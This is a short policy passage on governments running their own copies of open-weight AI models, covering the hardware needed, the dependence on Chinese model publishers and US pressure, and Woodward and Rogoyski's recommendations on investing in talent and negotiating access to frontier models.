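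Open-weight models make it affordable for a country to run its own copy of a capable model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of 18 H100s. In practice, a ministry might need three or four servers to run one copy, and many more to serve many users. No foreign government could switch that copy off. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

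Woodward and Rogoyski find that this option is more capable than people assume, but also more politically vulnerable. The strongest open models come mainly from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing new ones, and the US government could press its allies not to use them. A country that relied on a downloaded model could keep using it but might not get the next version. It would also need skilled staff to test the model for security flaws and adapt it, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend long-term investment in talent as well as hardware.

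They also recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access to frontier models. Some countries with little compute have a lot to offer in return, such as Dutch lithography machines or South Korean memory. A country without such a critical supply has less bargaining power, and any guarantee would still depend on future American governments honoring it.
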